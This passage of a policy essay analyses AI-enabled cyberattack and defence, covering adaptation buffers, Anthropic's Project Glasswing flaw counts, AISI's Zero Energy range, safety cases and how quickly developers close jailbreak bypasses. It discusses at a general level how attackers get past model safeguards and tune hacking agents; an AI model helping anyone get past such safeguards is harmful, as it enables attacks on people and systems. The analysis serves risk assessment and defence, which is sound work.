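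Who gains also depends on the type of defence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race in which AI improves both attackers and defenders. Defenders who rely on detection have to improve it every time attackers get better. If they instead remove a dangerous function from a system, no attacker can misuse it, however skilled. For instance, a bank could build an AI assistant that has no means of sending money abroad. Such redesign becomes more valuable compared with detection the faster AI advances.

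The two researchers work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and their numbers are only illustrative. Their conclusion also depends on the removal being complete, whereas immobilisers blocked only one way of starting a car.

### Data that would test the models

Most of the disagreement comes from a few quantities that somebody could measure.

| Quantity | Model that depends on it | Possible data |
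|---|---|---|
| How often both sides find the same flaws | Garfinkel and Dafoe; Faghani | Results of different AI tools run on the same code |
| How many new flaws programmers add | Yun and colleagues; Faghani | Flaws per million lines, by the year of the code |
| How the number of attackers per flaw changes | Cosandal and colleagues | Daily counts from sensor networks such as GreyNoise's |
| How often attackers act before the patch | Yun and colleagues | Patch dates matched with records of attacks |
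| How many flaws staff can fix | Faghani; Cosandal and colleagues | Companies' repair records before and after they adopt AI |

The overlap between tools is probably the easiest to measure, because researchers can do it without any attackers. They could give several AI models the same large program and compare the lists of flaws the models find. If the lists overlap heavily, a defender who searches first would remove much of what an attacker could find later, but if they overlap little, attackers with a different model, or just more attempts, would still find many flaws.

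Sensor counts are harder to interpret, because one attacker with hundreds of agents can look like hundreds of attackers. Most large companies keep repair records, but a list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker, so companies have good reason to keep it private. Faghani thinks data from even one large organisation would make the model considerably more realistic. Monthly totals would be enough for the queue calculations, and a company could publish them without naming any flaw.

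## Does giving defenders a head start work?

Defenders gain the most from searching for flaws first while attackers don't yet have equally good search tools. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer. It lasts from when defenders know what AI will soon let attackers do until models with that ability are widely available.

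The buffer ends because reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. Training the best model costs more every year, so few companies can do it and a government can keep track of them, but matching what last year's best model could do costs much less than it did last year. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A terrorist who wants help attacking a power grid can use any model that is good enough for the task, even if it isn't the best.

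Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost of matching it falls to a tenth each year. A group with $100,000 can afford its own version after

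log10(100,000,000 / 100,000) = 3 years

A policy that doubles the cost of training makes the group wait only another 3.6 months. If the cost falls to a hundredth each year instead of a tenth, the total wait shrinks to 18 months. The buffer also ends immediately if a company publishes a comparable model or somebody steals one, because the group then doesn't have to train its own.

### Making the buffer longer

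Developers can postpone the end of the buffer by keeping a new model private for months or years, which Toner supports temporarily but not permanently. They can also start the buffer earlier by predicting dangerous abilities sooner. Some companies run trials that measure uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases an attacker's chance of success or the scale of harm. Toner thinks such trials had already given enough warning about models that help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences should have begun.

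A head start only helps if defenders use it. Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building new security tools with the best available models, and planning for recovery from large cyberattacks. For biological attacks, she suggests screening synthetic DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

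Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable systems, and the buffer lasts 12. If they start on the first day, their exposure window is 6 months. If they spend the first 4 months deciding what to do, the window is 10 months, the same as if the buffer had been 4 months shorter.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would help if humans lost control of an AI system, because societies have often adapted to criminals with better tools but have no experience with machines more capable than people.

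### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has since run something close to a trial of this idea. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how selected defenders would use it first, because Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to less careful developers. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access at launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. About 150 more joined the programme from June.

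Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The people who maintain each program had patched both flaws by the time of the announcement.

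Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software itself. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

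Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anybody has checked it. The outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, so their 94% confirmation rate doesn't cover the rest. The rate also includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers didn't intend to fix.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The other 1,862 went through the outside firms, which had confirmed more than three times that many. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has had time to report many of the others.

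By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in June, when the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. The share rose even though the number of reports had tripled, and it may rise further as maintainers work through the newer ones.

In this table, a patch is a fix that the developer has released. Users still have to install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime, so the defenders' head start on any one flaw ends when the patch is released.

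### Results among the partners

Companies that searched their own software report much larger numbers. In its first update on *Project Glasswing*, published on 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

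Firefox is the clearest success, because the same organisation found the flaws, fixed them and sent the new version to users. Similar evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable public model. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them by then. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because the customers could also choose which flaws to fix.

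The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws by July. Anthropic's open-source searches added 5,500 between April and October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Only some partners answered the survey that produced their figure. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, but partners with impressive results may have been more willing to reply.

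The survey figure counts flaws that partners verified, whether or not they fixed them, and outsiders can't check it. It is larger than the 93,450 flaws that developers and researchers worldwide published between January and early November 2026, so most of the partners' flaws must be missing from the public record. That is plausible, since a company that repairs its own servers has no customers to warn, but it means that Anthropic and its partners are the only source for the programme's largest result.

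### 217 fixes or 629?

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked just 15 more as fixed. Garrity also tracked 442 entries in the public catalogue that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of those flaws.

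Patrick Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and that its article ends with an advertisement for its products. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI search for flaws in open-source software, checked the article against Anthropic's dashboard. The individual numbers were correct, but 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in a ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

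The ledger lets Anthropic record a flaw without revealing it. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, outsiders can't see which project is affected or whether its maintainers have patched it, which makes the 629 hard to verify. In September, VulnCheck disputed the dashboard's figure, then 421, because it did not match the ledger.

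The choice between the two patch counts matters less than the total they are divided by. Maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't been told about, so the fair total is the 5,087 that had been reported to them. They had patched 4% of those by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's.

Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, and he takes this as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. The increase therefore shows that Claude kept finding the same flaws, and it doesn't measure how often outsiders find them.

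Attackers exploited two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%, which is close to the share of all published flaws that they are known to use. This doesn't show whether the programme was worthwhile. The flaws could have been of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects, or users could have installed the patches before attackers tried to exploit the flaws, which was the aim. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to compare flaws that defenders patched early with similar flaws that they didn't.

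### Too few people to check and repair

Before Anthropic reports a flaw through its usual process, a person reproduces it, judges how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and release it. By May, some maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down. Finding flaws had become easier than checking, reporting and patching them, and that remaining work formed a queue like those Faghani modelled.

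Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. This figure and Verizon's 43-day median are probably too low because they cover only completed patches.

Unreliable severity ratings add to maintainers' work, because they have to read every report to find the urgent ones. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Since 26 October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because they receive so many.

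On 8 October 2026 Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which gives free vulnerability scans to open-source projects that sign up. AI agents check the findings instead of Anthropic's human reviewers, and projects get the reports as soon as they are ready. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company explains that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

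The reports seem to be good on average. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which security specialists examined 97 findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong. A developer at OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer". The encryption project wolfSSL found that 72 of its 74 reports were valid.

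But the 97 findings had all been rated serious, and the specialists were working for Anthropic. The results at curl were much more mixed. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, credited the scanner with finding one of the worst curl flaws of the past few years. In November he said that of 34 reports from Anthropic, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed an assessment. Both accounts can be accurate. Finding one severe flaw may justify the work of reading 34 reports.

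Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that the service moves the bottleneck to the maintainers and helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic confirms part of this in *OSS Scanner*, where it recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library maintained by two people in their evenings stays on the slower route, even if thousands of other programs depend on it. Unchecked reports also have no deadline. Anthropic normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, which pressures the developer to fix it, but for OSS Scanner that period starts only if Anthropic itself later confirms the flaw.

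Anthropic's funding has mostly been credits for using its models. At the launch it committed up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source work, including patching and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits help with fixing flaws as well as finding them, because AI can write patches. But The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that "Credits are not maintainers". They are most useful to projects that already have people to check the results.

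### How long did the buffer last?

The public buffer began on 7 April 2026, although some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. By May, OpenAI was also offering a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to defenders, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, forecast that many other developers would have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

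Strong models reached the public before that, but with safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) shows that by 6 October anyone could use Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic counted among its most capable models, with safeguards that block most security work. In a test of 50 hacking tasks reported by The Hacker News, the model completed 34 with the safeguards off. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. They blocked 46 even for vetted customers with the lowest level of special access, so they also hinder some defenders.

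A filter extends the buffer only until attackers get past it. The 50 tasks don't measure how well Anthropic's safeguards would work against attackers that learn from each failure, like those in the jailbreak tests described earlier.

The tools available in August were already good enough for some tasks. That month, Madhavapeddy's agents found the OCaml flaw from a rough idea of it, and the PaperCut attacker's agents worked out an attack from a patch and used it to break in. How long the buffer lasted therefore depends on which ability we mean.

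| What attackers could use | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Models able to find a flaw from a hint or exploit a patch | August 2026 at the latest | Under 5 months |
| Anthropic's strongest public models, with safeguards | October 2026 at the latest | 6 months |
| Models like Mythos Preview from many developers, perhaps without safeguards | December 2026 to June 2027 (forecast) | 8 to 14 months |

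Firefox had its 271 fixes within seven weeks, much less time than any of these periods. Open-source projects as a whole were much slower. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 in about two months, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace it would reach about 1,300 by June 2027, a quarter of the flaws that maintainers already knew about in November. Maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first, so the share of the danger that remains should be smaller than the share of flaws that remain.

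The head start still helped, because if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers could have begun looking for the same flaws on the same day as maintainers. The evidence supports a narrower version of Toner's proposal, in which a buffer of several months is enough for organisations that control their own code and updates. Projects that rely on a few volunteers would benefit more from extra people to do the repairs than from a longer buffer.

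### A head start in cryptography

Organisations can respond to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. They can switch to NIST's newer standards, which already existed and are designed to withstand quantum computers. With a software flaw, by contrast, somebody has to describe the problem to the developer before the developer can fix it.

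The two companies could therefore withhold far more information than Anthropic could in Project Glasswing. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms in their joint statement, and they are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

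This secrecy makes it harder for everyone else to judge how urgent the problem is, or which systems to replace first. The government's notices of 2 December differed in tone. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent, although the companies still recommend switching faster.

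Outsiders cannot calculate the length of this buffer, because its start is secret and its end depends on when someone else makes the same discovery, which could be soon. The two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out that laboratories outside America are also doing research. They did not say clearly whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, it would suggest that another developer with a similar model could find them too. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, much as they would from a rumour of a software flaw.

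Both companies have brought their own switch forward to 2027, and their critical systems will finish first. But even switching before any attacker can break the old encryption can't protect data that somebody has already copied. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption can be broken. The joint statement does not mention this problem.

Suppose a clinic sends a patient's file over the internet in December 2026 and an eavesdropper keeps a copy. The clinic switches to the new encryption standards in June 2027, and the eavesdropper learns to break the old encryption in 2030. The switch protects files sent after it, but the eavesdropper can then read the copied one. If that file should have stayed private until 2046, it is exposed for 16 years, and the clinic can't do anything after December 2026 to prevent this.

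Whether these weaknesses create that risk depends on what they affect, which the companies have not said. Some cryptography keeps data secret, while digital signatures prove who sent a message or made a software update. If the weaknesses affect only signatures, an organisation can stop accepting the old kind of signature when it switches, and later forgeries will fail. If they affect secrecy, switching earlier reduces how much readable data eavesdroppers can collect, but it can't protect the data they already have.

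## Do assessments of AI risk include the defender?

To decide whether defenders need a head start, we first have to estimate what a new AI model would let attackers do. Evaluators usually let the model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets, but most of these networks have no one defending them.

### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs some of the best-known tests of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI built a weak route into its earlier networks for the model to find, but did not build one into Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security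 Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no account there. It has to obtain the hash of an administrator's password, which gives it control of the Windows machines in the research department. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
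| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, the best model had finished only 3 of 10 attempts on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy. This suggests that its chance of success there is above 78%, since a model with a lower chance would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

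The runs are much weaker evidence about other targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many reservations about its own result. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. Unlike most companies, the simulated one had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems. The models also ran without their safeguards. But AISI thinks they could have done better with a bigger budget or a human guide.

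For a threat model, the test's most important omission is the security team. Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI was there to notice an intruder and respond. The test showed that the network's fixed defences couldn't stop the model on their own. It doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against a company whose staff are watching, or how many attackers will try.

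The summary of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But attacks may not increase as soon as offensive capability does. In September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

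### What a security team would change

Suppose a security team is equally likely to notice the intruder in any hour, takes 10 hours on average, and ends the attack as soon as it does. An attack that needs t hours then succeeds with probability

e^(−t/10)

At its median time of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra would succeed against this team 1.4% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours, would succeed 21% of the time, 15 times as often, although both models have perfect scores when no defender is watching. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would succeed 59% of the time.

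A test without defenders can still help an analyst account for them, provided that the testers publish how long attacks took as well as how often they succeeded. Those times may be too short, though. AISI writes that its earlier networks had no penalty for setting off alerts, and a model that tried to avoid detection would probably take longer.

Noticing an intruder may also not be enough to stop an attack. In August 2026, CISA described how its red team had attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time with the same methods. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation spotted the first malicious file and disconnected the infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. The other organisation's security team never reacted. The red team took over the whole Windows network at both and reached the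 systems each organisation considered most sensitive.

Two organisations are too few to tell how much quick detection helps in general. But the formula above would have given the red team almost no chance against the first organisation, because it assumes that detection ends an attack.

### Tests with live defence

AISI has known about this gap for some time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that older hacking tests represented defensive monitoring poorly, and described the institute's plan to build networks with defensive tools. Zero Energy has some of those tools, but nobody acts on what they detect.

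For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University built eight networks with 156 machines in total. Some have honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user would touch, or software that blocks suspicious programs. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, or 46.3% with detailed hints. The AI systems altered their attack code to get past the blocking software, but they also set off honeypots and left warning signals. A real security team could act on those alarms, but a score that counts only completed tasks leaves them out.

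*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* ran the same attack with and without a defender, which is the most useful comparison. On two networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the best of three defensive set-ups. Each session lasted an hour, and the defending agents finished their first round of strengthening the machines within about 15 minutes. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from preparation rather than from reacting to the attacker. Researchers could measure how much came from preparation by switching the defender off after those 15 minutes.

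That study also includes a defender that, like CISA's security team, was fast but unsuccessful. On a company network, a small AI model noticed the attacker ten times as quickly as a leading model did, but the small model was the one that lost 11 of 13 machines. It had failed to change passwords and locked itself out.

The researchers argue that contests of this kind will stay difficult as AI improves, because attacker and defender both get the better model. That difficulty is useful in a benchmark, but most victims don't get the better model when attackers do. A dental practice may have no AI defender at all when an attacker uses the newest model against it. To estimate real risk, testers would need to pit new attackers against the defences organisations actually have, including those several years old.

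The defender also has to be quick. In the later contests by Balassone and colleagues, attackers on the company network had settled the outcome within two to three hours, so a human team that started looking at alerts the next morning would have made no difference.

### From test scores to damage

A success rate on a simulated network is still not an estimate of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to get from one to the other. They model nine kinds of attack, such as ransomware against small companies, and calculate the expected damage per year as

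attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The total damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 60, attempts per gang to 30, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $250,000, the total rises to $36 million, although none of the four numbers has doubled.

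An attacker has to get through every step, from entering the network to encrypting the files, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each step. If each of five independent steps works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time.

For the situation without AI, Murray and colleagues took the numbers mainly from records of the previous two or three years. They then needed estimates of how each number would change if attackers had AI of a given ability, measured by the hardest task the AI could solve in one of two existing tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine models, nine security specialists estimated the new numbers, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. AI models acting as experts estimated the numbers for the other eight, and a specialist checked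 these estimates for implausible values.

Each estimate is a range. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from every range, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. The resulting spread of possible totals reflects how unsure the experts were.

In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the risk. The risk was significantly higher still for AI that could reliably do every task in the tests. The specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases in these quantities than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, and publish them so that others can see where they disagree.

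The calculation accounts for defence mainly through the choice of target. A large company starts with better protection than a small one, but neither's protection changes. Murray and colleagues call their link between test scores and risk "static", meaning a given score implies the same danger whether AI reaches it this year or in five years. They acknowledge that they don't treat defenders' reactions in similar detail. They also assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, so a developer's safeguards can't lower the estimated risk either.

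This matters more because AI is improving quickly. Leading models solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025 and 60% later that year, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. On this test, attackers' AI has almost reached the top of the risk model's scale, but the risk model still assumes defences from before attackers used AI much.

The formula could easily include the defenders' response. In the ransomware example, suppose defenders bring the success rate back from 8% to 5% and the other numbers stay high. The year's damage would be about $29 million if they need six months and about $24 million if they need one month, compared with $36 million if they don't respond. Experts could estimate that delay as they estimate the other inputs. BountyBench would provide a starting point, because it tests whether AI can both exploit and patch flaws.

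However, experts would have to redo their estimates for each new defence plan, as with the event trees that the Department of Homeland Security used for bioterrorism.

### Letting only the attacker improve

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests for leaving out how attackers adapt, rather than how defenders do. A developer measures a model once, but an attacker who obtains the model can keep working on it. The researchers gave their imaginary attacker eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, which cost less than $36. With that budget, they raised an AI agent's success on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40%.

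The gain is relative to the starting point, so an agent that had solved 50 of 100 puzzles would now solve more than 70.

The attacker could improve the agent in five ways: by having it retry a puzzle, take more steps, rewrite its instructions after a failure, train on its own successes or reorganise how it worked. Rewriting the instructions showed the most potential. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* attributes such cheap gains to the clear feedback that hacking gives. Attackers know when they have broken into a system and can repeat whatever worked.

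The puzzles, though, have no defender who responds to the agent. An agent can retry a puzzle, but on a real network the first failed try might lock the account or alert somebody. Wei and colleagues partly allow for this by separating tasks where earlier actions have lasting effects from tasks where the agent can start afresh. They found that the risk differed a great deal between the two, but neither kind includes a defender who learns.

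The study convincingly corrects tests that assume attackers don't adapt. A model's score on release day understates what a determined attacker can do with it a month later. The 40% figure does not imply 40% more break-ins, because defenders can spend $36 too. They may gain less from it, since a security team that sees no break-ins for a week can't tell whether its defences worked or nobody attacked.

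### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Analysts often have to rely on people's judgement to estimate the risk of rare disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics, respondents estimated the annual risk under three conditions: at baseline, with more capable AI, and with that AI plus safeguards. The difference between the last two answers is an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk, which most capability tests don't provide.

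An annual risk figure with safeguards applies only once the safeguards are working, so it omits the risk before then. As a hypothetical example, suppose the risk of such an epidemic is 0.2% a year at baseline, 1% with AI, and 0.3% with AI and safeguards. Over five years, the total risk is about 1.5% if the safeguards work from the first day, 4.9% if they never arrive, and 2.9% if governments need two years to introduce them, with most of that 2.9% coming from those two years.

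Researchers could ask for this directly by adding a survey question about when the safeguards would be working at scale. Nobody will be able to check the answers soon, because even at a risk of 1% a year, about nine in ten decades would pass without such an epidemic.

### Closing bypasses quickly

Developers can argue that a model is safe enough to release by writing a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people do serious harm.

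The developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards and records how much effort this takes. A model of uplift then converts the effort into an estimate of misuse, since some would-be attackers give up when it takes too long. The red team keeps working after release. If it finds an easier way through, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to fix the problem before the risk becomes unacceptable. Under this argument, the safeguards don't have to be perfect as long as the developer finds and closes new bypasses quickly.

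*Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied how a developer might block a new jailbreak after seeing a few examples of it. An AI model generates many similar jailbreaks from those examples, and the developer uses them to train a filter to block the whole family. This works best when new attacks resemble earlier ones.

Tests of safeguards usually leave out this process. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the result is for one set of attacks, so it treats the attacker as fixed, just as Zero Energy treats the defender as fixed. Published safeguards make misuse harder, but attackers who keep adapting have generally found ways past even the strongest.

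Everything then depends on response lag. Suppose attackers discover a new bypass every 30 days on average, at random times, and each works for L days before the developer closes it. The share of days on which at least one bypass works is

1 − e^(−L/30)

| Days each bypass works | Share of days with a working bypass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 22 | 52% |
| 90 | 95% |

The count has to start when attackers find the bypass. If a developer fixes every reported problem within a day, but attackers share each bypass privately for three weeks before the developer hears of it, the correct figure is 52%, not the 3% in the top row. Quick fixes may encourage attackers to keep bypasses private, because a bypass lasts longer if fewer people know about it.

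The same lag in fixing bypasses can be acceptable for one kind of harm and too long for another. Someone who needs an AI system for a single afternoon, to write one piece of malicious software, can wait for a day when a bypass works. Someone who needs help throughout a year of laboratory work would repeatedly lose access if each bypass lasted only a week. A safety case based on quick repairs is therefore more persuasive for harms that require long projects.

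Repairing a model after release also requires the developer to keep control of it. If a company publishes its model for anyone to download, people can keep using the old copy without later repairs. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer could close every bypass within a day and have a sound safety case for its own product, while attackers moved to a downloadable model.

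### Rules for release

Some companies have written rules about which abilities require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

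This threshold depends on current defences. If power companies and hospitals became much harder to attack, a model that counts as Critical today might not count next year. The reverse could happen if defences decayed. But a system can count as "hardened" without anyone monitoring it. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although Zero Energy had no security team. Counting such systems is sensible when deciding when to add safeguards, because many real networks have nobody watching at night.

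A competitor's actions can also change the requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Such a clause assumes that only the added danger, or marginal risk, should count. Suppose a first unprotected model leads to 50 more serious attacks a year. A second, equally good one might add only 5, because most attackers already use the first. The second developer can fairly say that its release adds little risk, and so can the third and the fourth. But if the first developer later adds safeguards or withdraws its model, attackers can move to the others, and the 50 attacks continue. The later developers' estimates were correct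 only as long as another developer kept an unprotected model available.

Marginal risk also depends on timing. If hospitals need a year to replace systems that the first model can break into, a second model released after one month may bring in new attackers, for example because it is cheaper, while most hospitals are still exposed. Releasing it after 13 months would do less harm. A company that applies such a clause should therefore consider how much progress defenders have made since the rival's release, as well as what attackers can already use. Project Glasswing treated defenders' need for time as a reason to hold a model back, and a written rule could do the same by listing the repairs that must be in place before release.

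## When is it reasonable to count on defenders adapting?

A developer who releases an AI model because hospitals are repairing their systems is relying on unfinished repairs. Mozilla finished similar work on Firefox within weeks, but by November 2026 open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Six conditions help predict whether defenders will keep up with a new threat, and an analyst can look for evidence on each before any attack.

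### Six conditions to check

Defenders can adapt only if somebody notices the threat in time. Having a warning system is weak evidence that somebody will, since the American fleet in Millennium Challenge had an intelligence warning and still lost 19 ships. An unannounced test gives better evidence. For example, a health ministry could send a hospital laboratory a harmless sample that resembles a dangerous virus, then count the days until the result reaches someone who can order a response.

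Counting on defenders to adapt is reasonable only if their response lag is short compared with the time the threat takes to double. Past responses are a better guide to that lag than plans are. For example, the 2002 American smallpox vaccination plan fell far short of its first target.

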